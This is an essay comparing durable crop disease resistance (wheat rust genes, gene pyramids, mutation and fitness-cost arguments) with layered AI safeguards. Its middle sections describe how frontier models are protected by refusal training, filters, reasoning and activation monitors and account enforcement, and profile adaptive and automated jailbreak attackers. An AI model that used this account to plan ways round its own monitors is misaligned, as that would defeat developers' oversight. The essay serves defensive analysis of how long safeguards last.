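# Do the lessons of durable crop resistance apply to AI safeguards facing intelligent attackers?

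## Crop disease resistance, AI safeguards and the question of transfer

Plant breeders protect crops from disease by breeding varieties that carry resistance genes, but pathogens evolve to overcome those genes. Some resistance fails within a few years of a variety's release, and some lasts for decades over very large areas. Lasting resistance is usually explained partly by pathogens' lack of foresight. They change by random mutation, so they rarely acquire several particular mutations at once when they need all of them to overcome resistance. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) similarly protect their models with safeguards, meaning technical or organisational measures that stop people from using an AI system to do serious harm, and some users try to get past them. Those users can study the safeguards, learn from failures and plan several steps ahead, and AI systems can increasingly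 do the same. It is therefore unclear whether the lessons of durable crop resistance apply to AI safeguards.

Partial resistance tends to outlast strong resistance, but the fact that pathogens mutate at random may not be the main reason. *Quantitative Resistance to Plant Pathogens in Pyramiding Strategies for Durable Crop Protection* (2017) lists five possible reasons, and only one is that a pathogen is unlikely to acquire several mutations. Another is that partial resistance lets ordinary strains of the pathogen survive, so a mutant that overcomes it gains only a small advantage.

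### Resistance to wheat rust

The fungus *Puccinia graminis* causes stem rust in wheat. Its spores travel on the wind, and a spore that infects a plant can grow into a pustule that releases many more. Breeders use two broad kinds of resistance against the disease.

Major-gene resistance is strong resistance from one plant gene, and a pathogen can often defeat it with one genetic change. *The past, present and future of breeding rust resistant wheat* (Ellis, Lagudah and colleagues, 2014) explains why. The rust fungus secretes proteins into the plant that help it infect. A typical major gene encodes a receptor that recognises one of those proteins and triggers a defence in which plant cells around the infection die and the fungus stops growing. If a mutation changes the fungal protein so that the receptor no longer recognises it, the defence never starts, so the fungus does not have to disable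 any of the plant's machinery.

A strain with such a mutation is virulent, meaning here that it can infect plants that carry a particular resistance gene. The same strain can therefore be virulent on one variety and harmless to another. Usage varies between authors. Burdon, Barrett and colleagues (2014), in *Guiding deployment of resistance in cereals using evolutionary principles*, call virulence in this sense "infectivity", and use "aggressiveness" for how fast and how heavily a strain develops after infection.

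The best-known case is *Sr31*, a gene that breeders moved into wheat from rye. The International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT) supplies breeding lines to programmes around the world. By the late 1980s, according to its *Breeding Strategies for Resistance to the Rusts of Wheat* (1988), about 60% of the lines in one international wheat nursery carried *Sr31*, and nobody had reported a stem rust strain that could overcome it. The gene worked against every known strain for about 30 years. Then, in 1998–1999, scientists in Uganda detected a strain, now called Ug99, that infected plants carrying it. Growers came to rely on two other genes, *Sr24* and *Sr36*, but variants of Ug99 overcame those too, according to *Resistance Gene Pyramiding in Wheat (Triticum aestivum L.)* (Kwiatek, Bobrowska and colleagues, 2026). The Ug99 group now has 15 documented variants in at least 13 countries,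 according to *Mapping and Candidate Gene Analysis of an All-Stage Stem Rust Resistance Gene*.

Plant pathologists call this loss of resistance "breakdown". It happens when a virulent strain, one that can overcome the resistance, arises and then becomes common. *Combining Selective Pressures to Enhance the Durability of Disease Resistance Genes* (Bourguet 2016) calls the threshold for "common" arbitrary and dependent on economic circumstances. Thirty years was unusually long. CIMMYT (2021) warns that virulent rust mutants can evolve within three to five years once farmers grow a major gene on a large scale.

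Quantitative resistance is partial resistance, usually from many genes of small effect, that slows disease without stopping it. In wheat, much of it comes from "adult-plant" genes, which act mainly in mature plants. The wheat variety Hope, released in 1926, carried several major genes together with an adult-plant gene, *Sr2*. It came through the severe North American stem rust epidemic of 1935 so well that many people thought its resistance was permanent. A new strain that appeared in 1950 defeated the major genes and badly damaged varieties descended from Hope. *Sr2* still slows stem rust after almost a century of use, though Ellis and colleagues stress that alone it gives too little protection when infection is heavy. Breeders therefore combine such genes, and four or five together usually bring a plant close to immunity. When pathogens do adapt to quantitative resistance, researchers expect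 its effect to weaken gradually, whereas a major gene tends to fail suddenly.

The distinction between the two kinds has exceptions. A major gene called *mlo* has protected European spring barley from powdery mildew since 1979. Brown (2021), in *Achievements in breeding cereals with durable disease resistance in Northwest Europe*, explains that it is one of a small minority of major genes that control the plant's defences directly, without recognising any particular strain. Ellis and colleagues describe an adult-plant gene that worked against every Australian isolate of another wheat disease, stripe rust (also called yellow rust), but failed when they tested it against strains from China. They call the belief that all adult-plant genes will last "potentially dangerous".

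A gene pyramid is two or more resistance genes combined in one plant variety. The genes can be major, quantitative or a mixture. Breeders build pyramids because they assume a pathogen is less likely to acquire virulence to several genes at once than to one, which is the joint-mutation argument. A variety counts as a pyramid however long its resistance lasts. In one recent pyramid, researchers inserted a block of five stem rust resistance genes into wheat. It gave very strong resistance in the field, but they still found a fungal isolate that was virulent to several of the five. In Britain, where the climate suits yellow rust, breeders combined up to four major genes in a variety, and the disease overcame those combinations.

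### Johnson's definition of durable resistance

The standard definition of durable resistance goes back to Roy Johnson of the Plant Breeding Institute in Cambridge, who described it in *Durable Resistance* (1981) as resistance that stays effective while the variety carrying it is widely grown. *Exploitation of the genetic potential of Thinopyrum and Agropyron genera* reports a fuller version from 1983, which requires the resistance to stay effective for a long period, over an extensive area and in an environment that favours the disease. If a variety stays healthy in a dry region where rust seldom appears, that is not evidence of durable resistance.

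The definition deliberately leaves out genes and mechanisms. Johnson argued in *Classical Plant Breeding for Durable Resistance to Diseases* that durable resistance has no single genetic model and no typical appearance. Breeders identify it by the fact that it has lasted. Trials cannot show early on whether resistance will last. In a chapter of the 1988 CIMMYT volume, Johnson pointed out that even trials at many sites cover a tiny area compared with commercial planting, so they give virulent strains little opportunity to emerge.

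*Durable Resistance to Crop Pathogens* notes that two of the definition's terms, "prolonged period" and "widespread use", are open to interpretation. A resistance can also satisfy the definition for decades and then fail, as *Sr31* did against Ug99. *Sr31* had worked so well that CIMMYT's breeders, who had combined it with *Sr2*, had virtually stopped looking for other sources of stem rust resistance when Ug99 arrived.

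### The layers around a frontier AI model

Developers usually protect a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, with several safeguards. Each safeguard that an attack must pass is a layer. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists three kinds: training the model to refuse, filtering both requests and answers, and monitoring the reasoning a model produces before it replies. Developers often back these up with account enforcement. They differ a good deal in which layers they use and how well they build them.

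The first layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. The other safeguards are outside the model and operate while it runs. An input filter, often a smaller AI model, classifies a user's request and blocks it if it looks dangerous. While the main model works on an answer, some monitors can examine the reasoning that it writes out before it replies, and others can examine its activations, the numbers that it computes to produce each word. An output filter then classifies the answer before the user gets it. In account enforcement, the company looks for patterns of suspicious use over a longer period and restricts or closes the accounts responsible.

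A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks work on one request and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI's threshold is more than three quarters of them. An attacker who has a universal jailbreak can reuse it instead of finding a new one for each request.

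The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which it gets past the safeguards. The two versions can differ widely. Suppose a tester applies one attack to 100 harmful requests and tries each request ten times. If the attack works at least once on 80 of the requests, but on only 200 of the 1,000 attempts, its success rate is 80% per request and 20% per attempt. The developer should use the per-request rate to judge the risk from an attacker who can retry freely, and a figure nearer the per-attempt rate for one whose account is closed after a couple of failures.

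### Where the two cases correspond

The pairs in this table are an analogy drawn for this comparison. They are not established findings in plant pathology or AI security, and each is inexact in some way.

| Crop disease | AI safeguards | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Deployed system: the model with its safeguards | A variety keeps its genes until farmers sow another. A developer can change a hosted system for all its users at once. |
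| Resistance gene | Layer | A typical major gene recognises one pathogen protein. A layer responds to many kinds of input, with errors, and two layers may share the same blind spot. |
| Spore | Attempt | A spore that fails leaves no descendants. An attempt that fails can still teach the attacker something. |
| Mutation | Change of attack | Mutations arise whether or not they help. A person can choose a change for a reason, and make several at once. |
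| Selection | Feedback | Selection works only through survival and reproduction. Feedback includes refusals, error messages, partial answers and other people's published results. |
| Fitness cost | Attacker's cost | A pathogen bears its cost in every generation that carries the change. An attacker may pay once, in money, time or a closed account, and then share the attack with people who pay almost nothing. |

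Fitness cost is the reproductive loss to a pathogen from carrying a change that overcomes resistance. It belongs in the table because plant pathologists count it among the reasons pyramids last. According to *Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding*, these costs are expected to accumulate as a pathogen acquires the mutations it needs to overcome a pyramid.

The first row leaves out a large difference in speed. According to Brown, a new winter cereal takes nine years or more to get from the first cross to a full recommendation for British farmers. A company can retrain and install a filter far faster. This advantage disappears if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can then run a copy the developer doesn't control.

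Crop diseases and attacks on AI safeguards also differ in how much success the attacker needs, which none of the rows captures. A few rust pustules do little to a harvest, and a farmer can live with a disease that spreads slowly, but one complete and correct answer might be enough for the worst kinds of misuse.

### Three attackers

"Attacker" covers at least three different things. The first is a mutating pathogen, such as the stem rust fungus. Its mutations are an undirected search, meaning that they try variations at random, without using knowledge of the target or of earlier results. Evolution as a whole is less random, because selection keeps the strains that reproduce best and later mutations build on them. For example, the Ug99 lineage already had virulence on *Sr31* when it acquired virulence on *Sr24*. But selection cannot favour a useless change now for the sake of what it will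 make possible later. The fungus compensates by producing enormous numbers of spores. Virulence can also come from sources other than new mutations. Virulent strains may already exist at low frequency, sexual reproduction recombines old genes, and wind can bring in foreign strains, probably even from Africa to Australia.

The second is a human expert, who makes far fewer attempts but learns more from each. An expert can read about how a developer built its safeguards, guess which layer blocked the last attempt and design the next one to test that guess. Security researchers call an attack adaptive when someone has designed or adjusted it to counter the particular defence it faces. An expert can also be a planning attacker, who models the defence, pursues subgoals and takes steps that bring no immediate reward. Many human attackers do none of this. FAR.AI distinguishes low-effort attackers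 from people with jailbreaking expertise, who learn from what works, and someone who pastes in a prompt from a public forum belongs in the first group.

The third is an AI system running its own search. A person gives it a goal and access to the target. The system then writes an attack, examines the response and decides what to try next, with little or no further direction. In principle, it can combine some of the pathogen's advantage in numbers with the expert's ability to learn from each failure.

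Automation alone does not put an attacker in this third class. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into building blocks for its tests, and its toolkit automatically recombined them and ran several hundred thousand prompts. Most of the insight in such a program comes from the people who found the original jailbreaks and chose the blocks, so the program is arguably closer to a rust fungus reshuffling its existing genes than to an expert working out why the last attempt failed.

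## The argument that several mutations rarely arise together

The joint-mutation argument, which is the usual case for gene pyramids, needs four premises:

1. Each resistance gene in the variety requires its own change in the pathogen.
2. The changes are independent, so a spore that has one of them is no more likely than any other spore to have the next.
3. The pathogen must acquire all the changes together.
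4. A strain with only some of the changes gains nothing from them.

If a pathogen needs a separate mutation to overcome each resistance gene, and the mutations are independent, the probability of getting them all together is the product of their individual probabilities. If overcoming only some of the genes also gives the pathogen no advantage, it can't get around those odds by accumulating mutations one at a time over several seasons.

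### The product rule

If a new spore has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying a mutation that overcomes one particular resistance gene, its chance of carrying the mutations for two genes is one in 10¹² (a trillion), and for three genes one in 10¹⁸. In general, if the chance is *u* for each of *n* genes, it is *u*ⁿ for the whole pyramid, and an epidemic that releases *N* spores should produce about *N* × *u*ⁿ spores that can infect the variety.

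Rust epidemics release so many spores that even a very rare mutant may appear. Suppose that *N* is 10¹⁵, a figure chosen only for illustration. The epidemic would produce about a billion spores that overcome one gene and about a thousand that overcome two, so two genes would be too few. Three would be plenty, because a triple mutant would turn up only once in a thousand such epidemics.

The answer is very sensitive to *u*, though, because a hundredfold error in *u* becomes a millionfold error for three genes. If the true chance were one in 10,000 per gene, the same epidemic would produce about a thousand triple mutants.

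Plant pathologists have made reassuring calculations of this kind for real crops. *Probability of Mutation to Multiple Virulence and Durability of Resistance Gene Pyramids* (Mundt, 1990) cites two. J. F. Schafer and A. P. Roelfs estimated in 1985 that the stem rust fungus would need four times the wheat area of the United States to produce one mutant able to infect a variety with six resistance genes. H. Wheeler and S. Diachun suggested in 1983 that four or five genes might keep a variety resistant for centuries. Schafer and Roelfs must have assumed that mutations to virulence are much more common than one in a million, because at that rate six genes would require 10³⁶ spores, more than any area of wheat could produce.

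The product rule became so standard that *Crop immunity against viruses* calls it the "dogma" behind pyramiding. But it has conditions that are easy to forget, which Delmotte, Bourguet and colleagues give in *Combining Selective Pressures to Enhance the Durability of Disease Resistance Genes*: strains virulent to the genes must not already exist, none of the genes can have broken down before breeders combine them, and the genes should work in different ways.

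### Gene number and durability in Canadian wheat

If pyramids last mainly because joint mutations are rare, varieties with more genes should last much longer. Mundt looked for that pattern in spring wheat from western Canada. The table shows the seven varieties from 1951–1978 for which researchers knew at least some of the stem rust resistance genes.

| Variety | Year of licence | Known stem rust genes | Has *Sr6* | Resistance by 1978 |
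|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selkirk | 1953 | 6 | Yes | Held |
| Canthatch | 1959 | 5 | No | Lost |
| Pembina | 1959 | 3, plus unidentified genes | Yes | Held |
| Manitou | 1965 | 3, plus unidentified genes | Yes | Held |
| Neepawa | 1969 | 1, plus unidentified genes | No | Held |
| Pitic 62 | 1969 | 2 | No | Lost |
| Napayo | 1972 | 3, plus unidentified genes | Yes | Held |

Canthatch failed with five resistance genes, and three older varieties with four each (Thatcher, Renown and Redman) had failed too. One gene, *Sr6*, predicts the outcome better than the number of genes does, since all four varieties with *Sr6* stayed resistant and two of the three without it failed. *Sr6* can't have protected them alone, because strains virulent to it were common in North America. One suggestion is that virulence to *Sr6* weakens the fungus when combined with virulence to certain other genes.

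Selkirk's durability is weaker evidence for the product rule than its six known genes suggest. The variety covered up to 85% of Manitoba's wheat area between 1955 and 1965 and stayed resistant. But breeders had already used four of the six genes in Renown and Redman, and strains that could infect both of those varieties existed before Selkirk came out, so only two of its genes were new to the fungus. At one in a million per gene, one spore in 10¹² could overcome both new genes, compared with one in 10³⁶ if all six had been new.

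Scientists also found strains in North America that could overcome all six of Selkirk's genes, so the supposedly improbable combination did arise. Those strains never became common, apparently because they reproduced too poorly. P. R. Day had warned in 1974 that practical experience usually can't show whether a variety stays healthy because the virulent mutant never arises or because it arises and reproduces badly.

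Seven varieties, four of them with unidentified genes, are far too few to show that the number of genes is unimportant, and Mundt called the data inconclusive at best. But the same Canadian record, which other authors had cited in support of the joint-mutation argument, doesn't support that argument much either.

### The reply from Kolmer, Dyck and Roelfs

J. A. Kolmer, P. L. Dyck and A. P. Roelfs defended pyramids in the journal *Phytopathology* in 1991. Mundt summarised their argument and responded to it in a second letter, *Probability of Mutation to Multiple Virulence and Durability of Resistance Gene Pyramids: Further Comments* (1991).

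Both sides agreed that combining genes had made wheat resistance last longer, but they disagreed about why. Mundt formally defined the disputed explanation, under the name "probabilities hypothesis", as the claim that varieties with several major genes are durable because a pathogen is unlikely to mutate independently to virulence on all of them. Under this hypothesis, the chance of that happening equals the product of the separate mutation rates. Someone can reject the hypothesis and still recommend combining genes. For example, the necessary mutations might leave the pathogen too weak to compete, or a breeder who combines several genes might be more likely to include one that would have lasted by itself.

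The best evidence from Kolmer, Dyck and Roelfs concerned leaf rust, another fungal disease of wheat. Manitou and Neepawa relied on a single leaf rust resistance gene, *Lr13*, and both were susceptible by 1974. Chris and Era combined *Lr13* with *Lr34* and had stayed highly resistant since 1966 and 1972 respectively. Columbus combined it with *Lr16* and had stayed highly resistant since 1980. Resistance lasted only in the varieties that paired *Lr13* with a second gene, which looks like what we would expect if the joint-mutation argument were right.

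Mundt answered with planting figures. Varieties with *Lr13* as their only leaf rust gene covered 2% of the hard red spring wheat area on the Canadian prairies in 1966, 77% in 1975 and 69% in 1987. Strains virulent to *Lr13* must have been abundant, and any of them needed only one more mutation to infect Chris, Era or Columbus. The fungus had overcome *Lr13* in Manitou within nine years of the variety's release, so if single mutations were all that mattered, it should have overcome the second gene about as easily.

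This reply is convincing, and later field trials suggest that Chris and Era may have lasted mainly because they had *Lr34*, a quantitative gene that has stayed effective through more than 50 years of widespread use. In these trials, which Kwiatek and colleagues review, leaf rust severity was 84.3% on wheat lines with *Lr13* alone, 23.8% on lines with *Lr34* alone and 17.7% on lines with both, so *Lr34* provided nearly all the protection. At the time of the exchange, nobody could check whether *Lr34* was the main reason, because breeders had apparently never released varieties with only *Lr34* or only *Lr16*.

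The two sides also argued about Thatcher and Renown, which had shown moderate resistance to stem rust in nursery plots since 1963. Kolmer, Dyck and Roelfs objected to calling such varieties susceptible. But farmers had largely stopped growing them. Thatcher fell from 61.8% of Manitoba's wheat area in 1941 to 1.6% in 1961, and by then the air held few spores that could attack it. Under Johnson's definition, the nursery results can't show whether the varieties' resistance was durable, because they were no longer widely grown.

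### Mutations that come several at a time

The assumption that mutations arise independently also has problems. Mundt collected three laboratory experiments in which scientists used a chemical or radiation to mutate rust fungi, then tested which resistant plants the fungi could infect.

G. D. Statler obtained 15 mutants of the wheat leaf rust fungus that had gained virulence. Only two had gained it at a single gene, and the other 13 at two to six genes. D. J. Griffiths and J. H. Carr used ultraviolet light on the oat crown rust fungus and found one mutant after screening only about 150 viable spores. It could infect six oat varieties that had resisted the original strain. H. H. Flor used X-rays to produce two flax rust mutants that could infect a resistant flax variety. Among 198 of their offspring, 16 could also infect three other varieties that had resisted the original rust.

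The simplest explanation is deletion. A rust fungus usually becomes virulent by losing the protein that the plant would have recognised. If the genes for several such proteins are neighbours on a chromosome, one deletion can remove them all. This contradicts the premise that the fungus needs a separate mutation to overcome each resistance gene. Flax rust may have another route. Researchers have described a gene in this fungus that switches off five of the genes whose products flax can recognise, so a single mutation that activated it could defeat five resistance genes.

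Kolmer, Dyck and Roelfs objected that powerful mutagens raise mutation rates far above natural levels. Mundt replied that this is irrelevant, because what matters is how often multiple changes occur relative to single ones. But raising mutation rates also raises that ratio, even when mutations are independent. If a treatment multiplies every mutation rate by 1,000, double mutations become a million times more common, and therefore 1,000 times more common relative to single ones.

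The crown rust experiment offers a better answer. A mutation rate high enough to give one spore six independent changes would have altered many of the other 150 or so, and Griffiths and Carr found no other mutants. But one isolate is weak evidence. Its virulence pattern matched that of field strains from Argentina and Israel, which Mundt took as a sign that the same combined change happens in nature, but a stray spore from a different strain could also explain the match.

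Records from Canadian fields are mixed. G. J. Green traced one group of stem rust strains through a series of single virulence changes, as Kolmer, Dyck and Roelfs emphasised, but found no such pattern in two other groups. One strain seemed to differ from its presumed ancestor at two virulence genes, until better test plants showed a difference at five or more. The presumed ancestor had appeared in 1950 and could attack every resistant variety in Canada except one. Kolmer, Dyck and Roelfs thought there was little evidence that multiple changes are common in the field, and cited wheat leaf rust and oat stem rust as evidence. But breeders had mostly released genes against those diseases one at a time, so the fungi had only needed single changes.

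None of this proves that several mutations occurred at once. Intermediate strains could have existed without anyone sampling them. Changes that arose separately can also come together in one strain through sexual reproduction. *Allelic variation of Avr genes in highly virulent strains explains severe wheat stem rust epidemics* notes that this can also happen when two strains exchange nuclei. Breeders might get closer to independence by combining genes that work through different molecular processes, since a pathogen would presumably need a different adaptation for each. Kwiatek and colleagues consider this plausible, but they know of no experiment that has compared how long such combinations last.

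### Viruses against bacteria with one or two defences

In *Building pyramids against the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, Gandon, Guillemet and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on bacteria and the viruses that infect them. An epidemic in bacteria takes one night, whereas a wheat epidemic can last decades and can't be rerun with one fewer resistance gene.

Many bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR. They store short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, and an enzyme cuts the DNA of any invading virus that matches one. A virus escapes if it mutates in the matching stretch, much as a rust fungus escapes a major gene by altering the protein that the plant recognises. The researchers used a strain with one extra spacer (A), a strain with a different one (B) and a strain with both (AB). They put these into small populations in which 90% of the bacteria were resistant and 10% were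 fully susceptible, with four versions of the resistant part:

- AB only, which is a pure pyramid
- half AB and half A
- half AB and half B
- half A and half B, with no pyramid at all

For each version and each starting dose of virus, they ran 96 replicate populations for 22 hours. They then placed a drop from each on layers of A, B and AB bacteria to see which defences the surviving viruses could overcome.

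The virus acquires an escape mutation at a given target about 2.8 times in ten million replications. If mutations at the two targets are independent, both should occur together about once in 13 trillion replications. In the researchers' mathematical model, the chance that the virus adapts is roughly proportional to the mutation rate wherever some bacteria have only one defence. In the pure pyramid, it is proportional to the square of the mutation rate, which is far smaller. The model also predicts that the virus will adapt about twice as often to the half-A, half-B populations as to those that combine AB with one single-defence strain, because in the former either mutation alone lets it infect some of the bacteria.

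The results broadly agreed with the predictions. The published estimates imply that the odds of the virus overcoming at least one defence were about 14 times as high in the populations with AB and B as in the pure pyramid, and about 30 times as high in those with A and B. The odds with A and B were 2.2 times those with AB and B, close to the predicted doubling. The doubling didn't appear in the comparison with AB and A, perhaps because the virus escapes A more easily than B.

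Viruses that could overcome both defences arose most readily in the half-A, half-B populations, where no bacterium had both. The odds of this were about six times as high there as in the pure pyramid. The viruses most likely acquired the two mutations one after the other.

The experiment is good evidence that the product rule works when its premises hold, and its design meets them almost completely. The two spacers match separate targets, so one mutation is unlikely to defeat both. The researchers detected no virus in the starting stock that could already overcome both. A virus with one escape mutation can't infect AB bacteria at all, and one night is too short for mutations to accumulate slowly, as they can over several growing seasons. Gandon and colleagues also leave genetic exchange between viruses out of their model and say that its effect on pyramids still needs study. A farmer who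 plants a pyramid can't count on any of these conditions.

### Fitness valleys

The premise that partial virulence is worthless can fail in several ways, depending on how well a strain reproduces with only one of two necessary mutations. If the first mutation is useful by itself, selection spreads it, and the second can then arise in any of an enormous number of descendants. The pathogen waits for one rare event and then another, so the two waits add up instead of multiplying. If the first mutation is neutral, the pathogen must cross what biologists call a fitness plateau. If it is harmful, the pathogen must cross a fitness valley, in which the single mutant reproduces worse than both the original strain and the double mutant.

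*The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2015) explains how a pathogen can cross a valley even though natural selection removes strains that reproduce badly. In a very small population, a slightly harmful mutation can take over by luck, and the second mutation can then arise on top of it. In a large population, the harmful mutation almost never takes over, but new carriers keep appearing. Each leaves some descendants before its line dies out, and one of those descendants may acquire the second mutation, a process biologists call stochastic tunnelling.

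Tunnelling is about 1/*δ* times as fast as waiting for both mutations to coincide, where *δ* is the reproductive disadvantage of the single mutant and is not too small. Let *s* be the advantage of the double mutant and *μ* the rate of the second mutation. A spore that acquires the first mutation has a chance of about 2*μs* of acquiring the second at the same moment and then succeeding. The chance that a line of single mutants eventually produces a successful double mutant is about 2*μs*/*δ*. With a disadvantage of 1%, tunnelling is about 100 times as fast, because a line of single mutants then includes about 100 individuals in total, on average, before it dies out.

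On a plateau the chance rises to about 2√(*μs*). If *μ* is one in a million and the double mutant has a 10% advantage, a double mutant arises and succeeds roughly 3,000 times as often as it would if both mutations had to occur at the same time. The product rule approximately holds when *δ* equals 1, meaning that a single mutant leaves no descendants.

Ochs and Desai found that when an easier improvement is also available, populations of intermediate size are the most likely to take it, even if it leads to an evolutionary dead end. Larger and smaller populations cross valleys more often. Rust populations are huge, and in the earlier example with 10¹⁵ spores, about a billion would carry any given single mutation at any one time.

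Ochs and Desai modelled asexual populations in general, so applying their results to wheat rust is an inference. A strain with only one of the two necessary mutations can't infect the pyramid, so *δ* is close to 1 there and the product rule should hold. But rust also grows on susceptible varieties in other fields, where the same strain may reproduce almost as well as its rivals. Those fields make the valley shallower and maintain a supply of single mutants. A neighbouring variety with only one of the genes is worse still, because a single mutant that overcomes that gene has an advantage there.

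Sexual reproduction can then combine single mutations. In simulations by Zaffaroni (2023), however, it helped doubly virulent strains to establish only when both kinds of single mutant were already common in the same place.

### Quantitative resistance

Very little of the joint-mutation argument applies to quantitative resistance, because a strain benefits from overcoming even one gene. Suppose a variety has five genes that each cut the fungus's spore production by 30%. Together they reduce it to about 17% of normal. A strain that overcomes only one of them produces about 24% of normal, or 43% more than its rivals on the same plants. Each further gene it overcomes brings another gain, so selection can build up the mutations one at a time.

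A large pathogen population would easily produce the mutations. If one spore in a million carries the mutation needed for a given step, 10¹⁵ spores include a billion that carry it. If quantitative resistance still lasts, it must be because each change spreads slowly, because it reduces the pathogen's fitness, or because no suitable mutation exists.

This is a problem for the argument because many durable pyramids include quantitative genes. Mundt's 2018 review, *Pyramiding for Resistance Durability: Theory and Practice*, found few published successes for pyramids made only of major genes. Most descriptions of durable pyramids concerned cereal rusts, and in those the varieties that lasted tended to combine major genes with partial, adult-plant resistance, the component to which the product rule applies least.

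The Canadian variety Carberry fits the pattern. According to Kwiatek and colleagues, it has stayed highly resistant to leaf rust even though the fungus is now virulent to *Lr2a*, *Lr13*, *Lr16* and *Lr23*. Two adult-plant genes, *Lr34* and *Lr46*, provide a substantial part of its resistance.

Simulation results are mixed. In *Assessing the durability and efficiency of landscape-based strategies to deploy plant resistance*, a major gene lasted longer when paired with a second major gene than with moderately effective quantitative resistance. This fits the argument that joint mutations are rare, but that rarity was not the main cause in the simulation. Mutants that could overcome both genes appeared quickly, but they took a long time to reach a resistant field and infect a plant there, and many died out between growing seasons. The modellers had also assumed a fitness cost that reduced infection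 of susceptible plants by 75%.

### How much durability the argument explains

How well the rarity of joint mutations protects a crop depends on the mutation rate. *Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding* reports simulations of major-gene pyramids at low and high rates. At low rates, strains virulent to one gene appeared within a year and strains virulent to both never did, so this rarity was enough to protect the crop. At high rates, doubly virulent strains appeared after half a year on average, but they took an average of 14 years to infect resistant plants and 24 years to become established, so almost all of the delay came after the mutations had happened.

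Real rates are uncertain and differ between genes, so the simulations can't show which case is typical. The historical record doesn't settle the question either. McDonald and Linde (2002) note that most well-documented collapses of resistance in cereals involved a single gene of large effect that farmers had planted very widely. *Quantitative Resistance to Plant Pathogens in Pyramiding Strategies for Durable Crop Protection* reports that the few direct comparisons suggest that major genes last longer in pyramids than in mixtures or rotations. Both observations are consistent with joint mutations being rare, but also with doubly virulent strains arising and then reproducing poorly.

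The argument is probably strongest for a new pyramid of major genes, if the pathogen has never encountered any of them and no other variety carries them singly. It can then explain why resistance survives its first years, but it explains the varieties with the best records much less well. Selkirk had only two new genes, and strains that could overcome all six of its known genes existed. Chris and Era were one mutation away from failure for years. *Sr2* and *Lr34* give partial resistance, so a pathogen would benefit from each small improvement against them.

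In the best-documented cases, much of crops' durable resistance seems to come from what happens after a pathogen has acquired the mutations it needs. If the resistance lasted mainly because several mutations rarely arise together, AI developers could learn little from it, because a person attacking an AI system's safeguards doesn't have to wait for several lucky changes to coincide.

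## Why weak selection and fitness costs also protect crops

A mutation that overcomes a resistance gene starts in a single spore and does a farmer no harm until its descendants are common. Several things can slow or stop that spread even when the pathogen needs only one mutation. If the resistance is partial, ordinary strains still reproduce on the crop, so an adapted strain has only a small advantage over them. The adaptation may also carry a fitness cost. Partial resistance also slows the epidemic, so the pathogen produces fewer spores and fewer mutants.

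### How fast an adapted strain takes over

Suppose that one spore in a million can overcome a resistance, and that the adapted strain's growth rate per generation exceeds the ordinary strain's by *s*. After *t* generations, the ratio of adapted to ordinary spores has grown by a factor of e^(*st*). The adapted strain therefore takes about 13.8/*s* generations to reach half the population, since 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million. That is about 28 generations if *s* is 0.5 and about 276 if *s* is 0.05. If the fungus has ten generations per growing season, the adapted strain reaches half the population in about three seasons in the first case and about 28 in the second.

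Only a very weak gene gives an adapted strain so small an advantage. If every field carries the gene and adaptation has no fitness cost, an advantage of 0.05 corresponds to a gene that cuts spore production by about 5%. A gene that cuts it by 30% gives an advantage of 0.36, and a strain that overcomes it takes over in about 39 generations, or four seasons.

In principle, breeders could combine strong protection with weak selection by using many weak genes. Thirty genes that each cut spore production by 5% would together cut it by almost 80%, and a strain that overcame one of them would produce only about 5% more spores. But in wheat, four or five adult-plant genes are usually enough to bring a plant close to immunity, so each must have a large effect. If five equal genes cut spore production by 95%, each cuts it by about 45%, and a strain that overcame one would take over in about 23 generations.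 Weak selection therefore can't be the only reason these varieties last for decades. Perhaps the necessary mutations don't exist, or they reduce the fungus's fitness too much.

The effect on spore numbers compounds in a similar way. If resistance cuts multiplication by 30% in every generation, then after ten generations of unchecked growth the fungus produces only about 3% as many spores and mutants. This matters a lot when mutants are so rare that a season might pass without one, but much less in the earlier example of an epidemic with 10¹⁵ spores, because 3% of that is still about 30 trillion.

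### Evidence from crops

Quantitative resistance has usually lasted much longer than major-gene resistance, according to Cowger and Brown's (2019) review, *Durability of Quantitative Resistance in Crops*. Some of it has still eroded as pathogens adapted, especially where farmers grew the resistant crops extensively and epidemics came regularly. The review also covers experiments that measured fitness costs in pathogens that had adapted to quantitative resistance, though researchers know little about how the adaptation works at the molecular level.

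Cowger and Brown argue that the published record probably understates how durable quantitative resistance is, because of publication bias. This is plausible, since a variety that loses its resistance makes a more interesting paper than one whose disease ratings stay the same for 20 years. They suggest instead using ratings from variety trials over many years, which would also include varieties whose resistance lasted.

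Researchers have also eroded resistance deliberately. *Quantitative Resistance to Plant Pathogens in Pyramiding Strategies for Durable Crop Protection* cites experiments in which they grew fungi or viruses on partially resistant plants, moved the survivors to fresh plants of the same kind, and repeated this until the pathogen adapted. In another laboratory experiment, the potato cyst nematode, a microscopic worm that attacks roots, took eight years of such selection to overcome a single resistance locus with a large effect, at a speed that depended on the plant's other genes.

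The best evidence that partial resistance slows adaptation comes from experiments in which it protected a major gene. In field experiments on oilseed rape, the fungus *Leptosphaeria maculans* overcame the major gene *Rlm6* in three years in plants that were otherwise susceptible, but took eight years in plants whose other genes gave partial resistance. A major gene in pepper also lasted longer against potato virus Y when breeders combined it with three partial-resistance loci. The virus needed more mutations to become virulent, which fits the joint-mutation argument. It also multiplied less, and selection for its virulent variants was slower, but these two effects are not part of that argument.

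### Stronger genes that failed sooner

Breeders can't easily test these reasons separately in the field, but modellers can in simulations. In *Durable resistance or efficient disease control*, Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues (2023) simulated rust epidemics over 30 years in a landscape of about 150 wheat fields. A susceptible variety covered a third of the area, and a variety with one adult-plant gene covered the rest. The researchers varied how strongly the gene worked, from 0% to 100%, and when it became active, from the first day of a 120-day season to day 90. The fungus could always overcome the gene with a single mutation, which had a probability of one in 10,000. Any difference in durability therefore came from selection, not from the number or rarity of the mutations.

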